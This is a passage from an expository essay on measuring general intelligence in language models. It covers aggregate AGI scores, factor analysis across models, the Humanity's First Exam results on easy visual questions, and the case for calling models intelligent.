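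A further problem with the 57% total is that points in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points for it even if it could not store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every domain. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, as McGrew and colleagues do for human *g*, so their total is best understood as an index.

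The zeros for memory storage also show a limit of the general factor. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't load on any factor. A factor extracted from such models would omit memory storage, however important it is to human intelligence. In people, the broad CHC abilities typically correlate at about 0.60 to 0.65.

### Easy questions that strong models miss

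Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam from questions that people find easy but AI models sometimes get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires success across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols.

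The failures are good evidence that a high score means something different for a model than for a person. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly count mugs, so a person writing a test for humans would see little reason to check. The same inference is unsafe for an AI model. In the equation for measurement invariance, α for some visual questions seems to be lower for models than for people of similar mathematical ability.

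But the exam can't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Someone could equally build an exam from questions that are easy for models and hard for people, such as recalling obscure facts from hundreds of fields.

It also matters whether a model lacks an ability or uses it unreliably. Given several tries, the top five models succeeded on every group of questions. Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence as *maximal* capacity, an occasional mistake counts for less than a consistent inability. But occasional mistakes may matter more to a company that relies on the model to be right every time.

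None of this rules out a general factor across models. A positive correlation between tests depends on how models compare with each other, so it can exist even if they all do worse than people at a visual task. Scores on the strict measure ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among 12 representative models, and models that do well on other tests may also do well on this one.

### The case for using the word anyway

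The strongest argument for calling language models intelligent is that people call one another intelligent without knowing whether a single mechanism is responsible. Psychologists measured human intelligence for a century without agreeing on what causes *g*, and some leading theories deny that it has a single cause. It would therefore be inconsistent to demand that AI researchers find one general mechanism before using the word. People also call dogs and orangutans intelligent without assuming that they think like humans.

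Gignac and Szodorai's definition supports calling models intelligent, because it requires success at novel goals and lets machines achieve them by different means from people. A model that contributes to progress on an open mathematical problem and can also write software and explain a legal argument has more than memorized answers. "Achievement" seems too weak a word for this, even if the model sometimes makes simple counting mistakes.

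The argument is persuasive about what some models can do, but it doesn't show that the general factor measures their intelligence. The ability to learn a language is central to human intelligence, yet it explains little of the difference in IQ between adults because nearly everyone has it. Likewise, whatever makes language models intelligent could be something they all have to about the same degree, in which case the general factor would not measure it.
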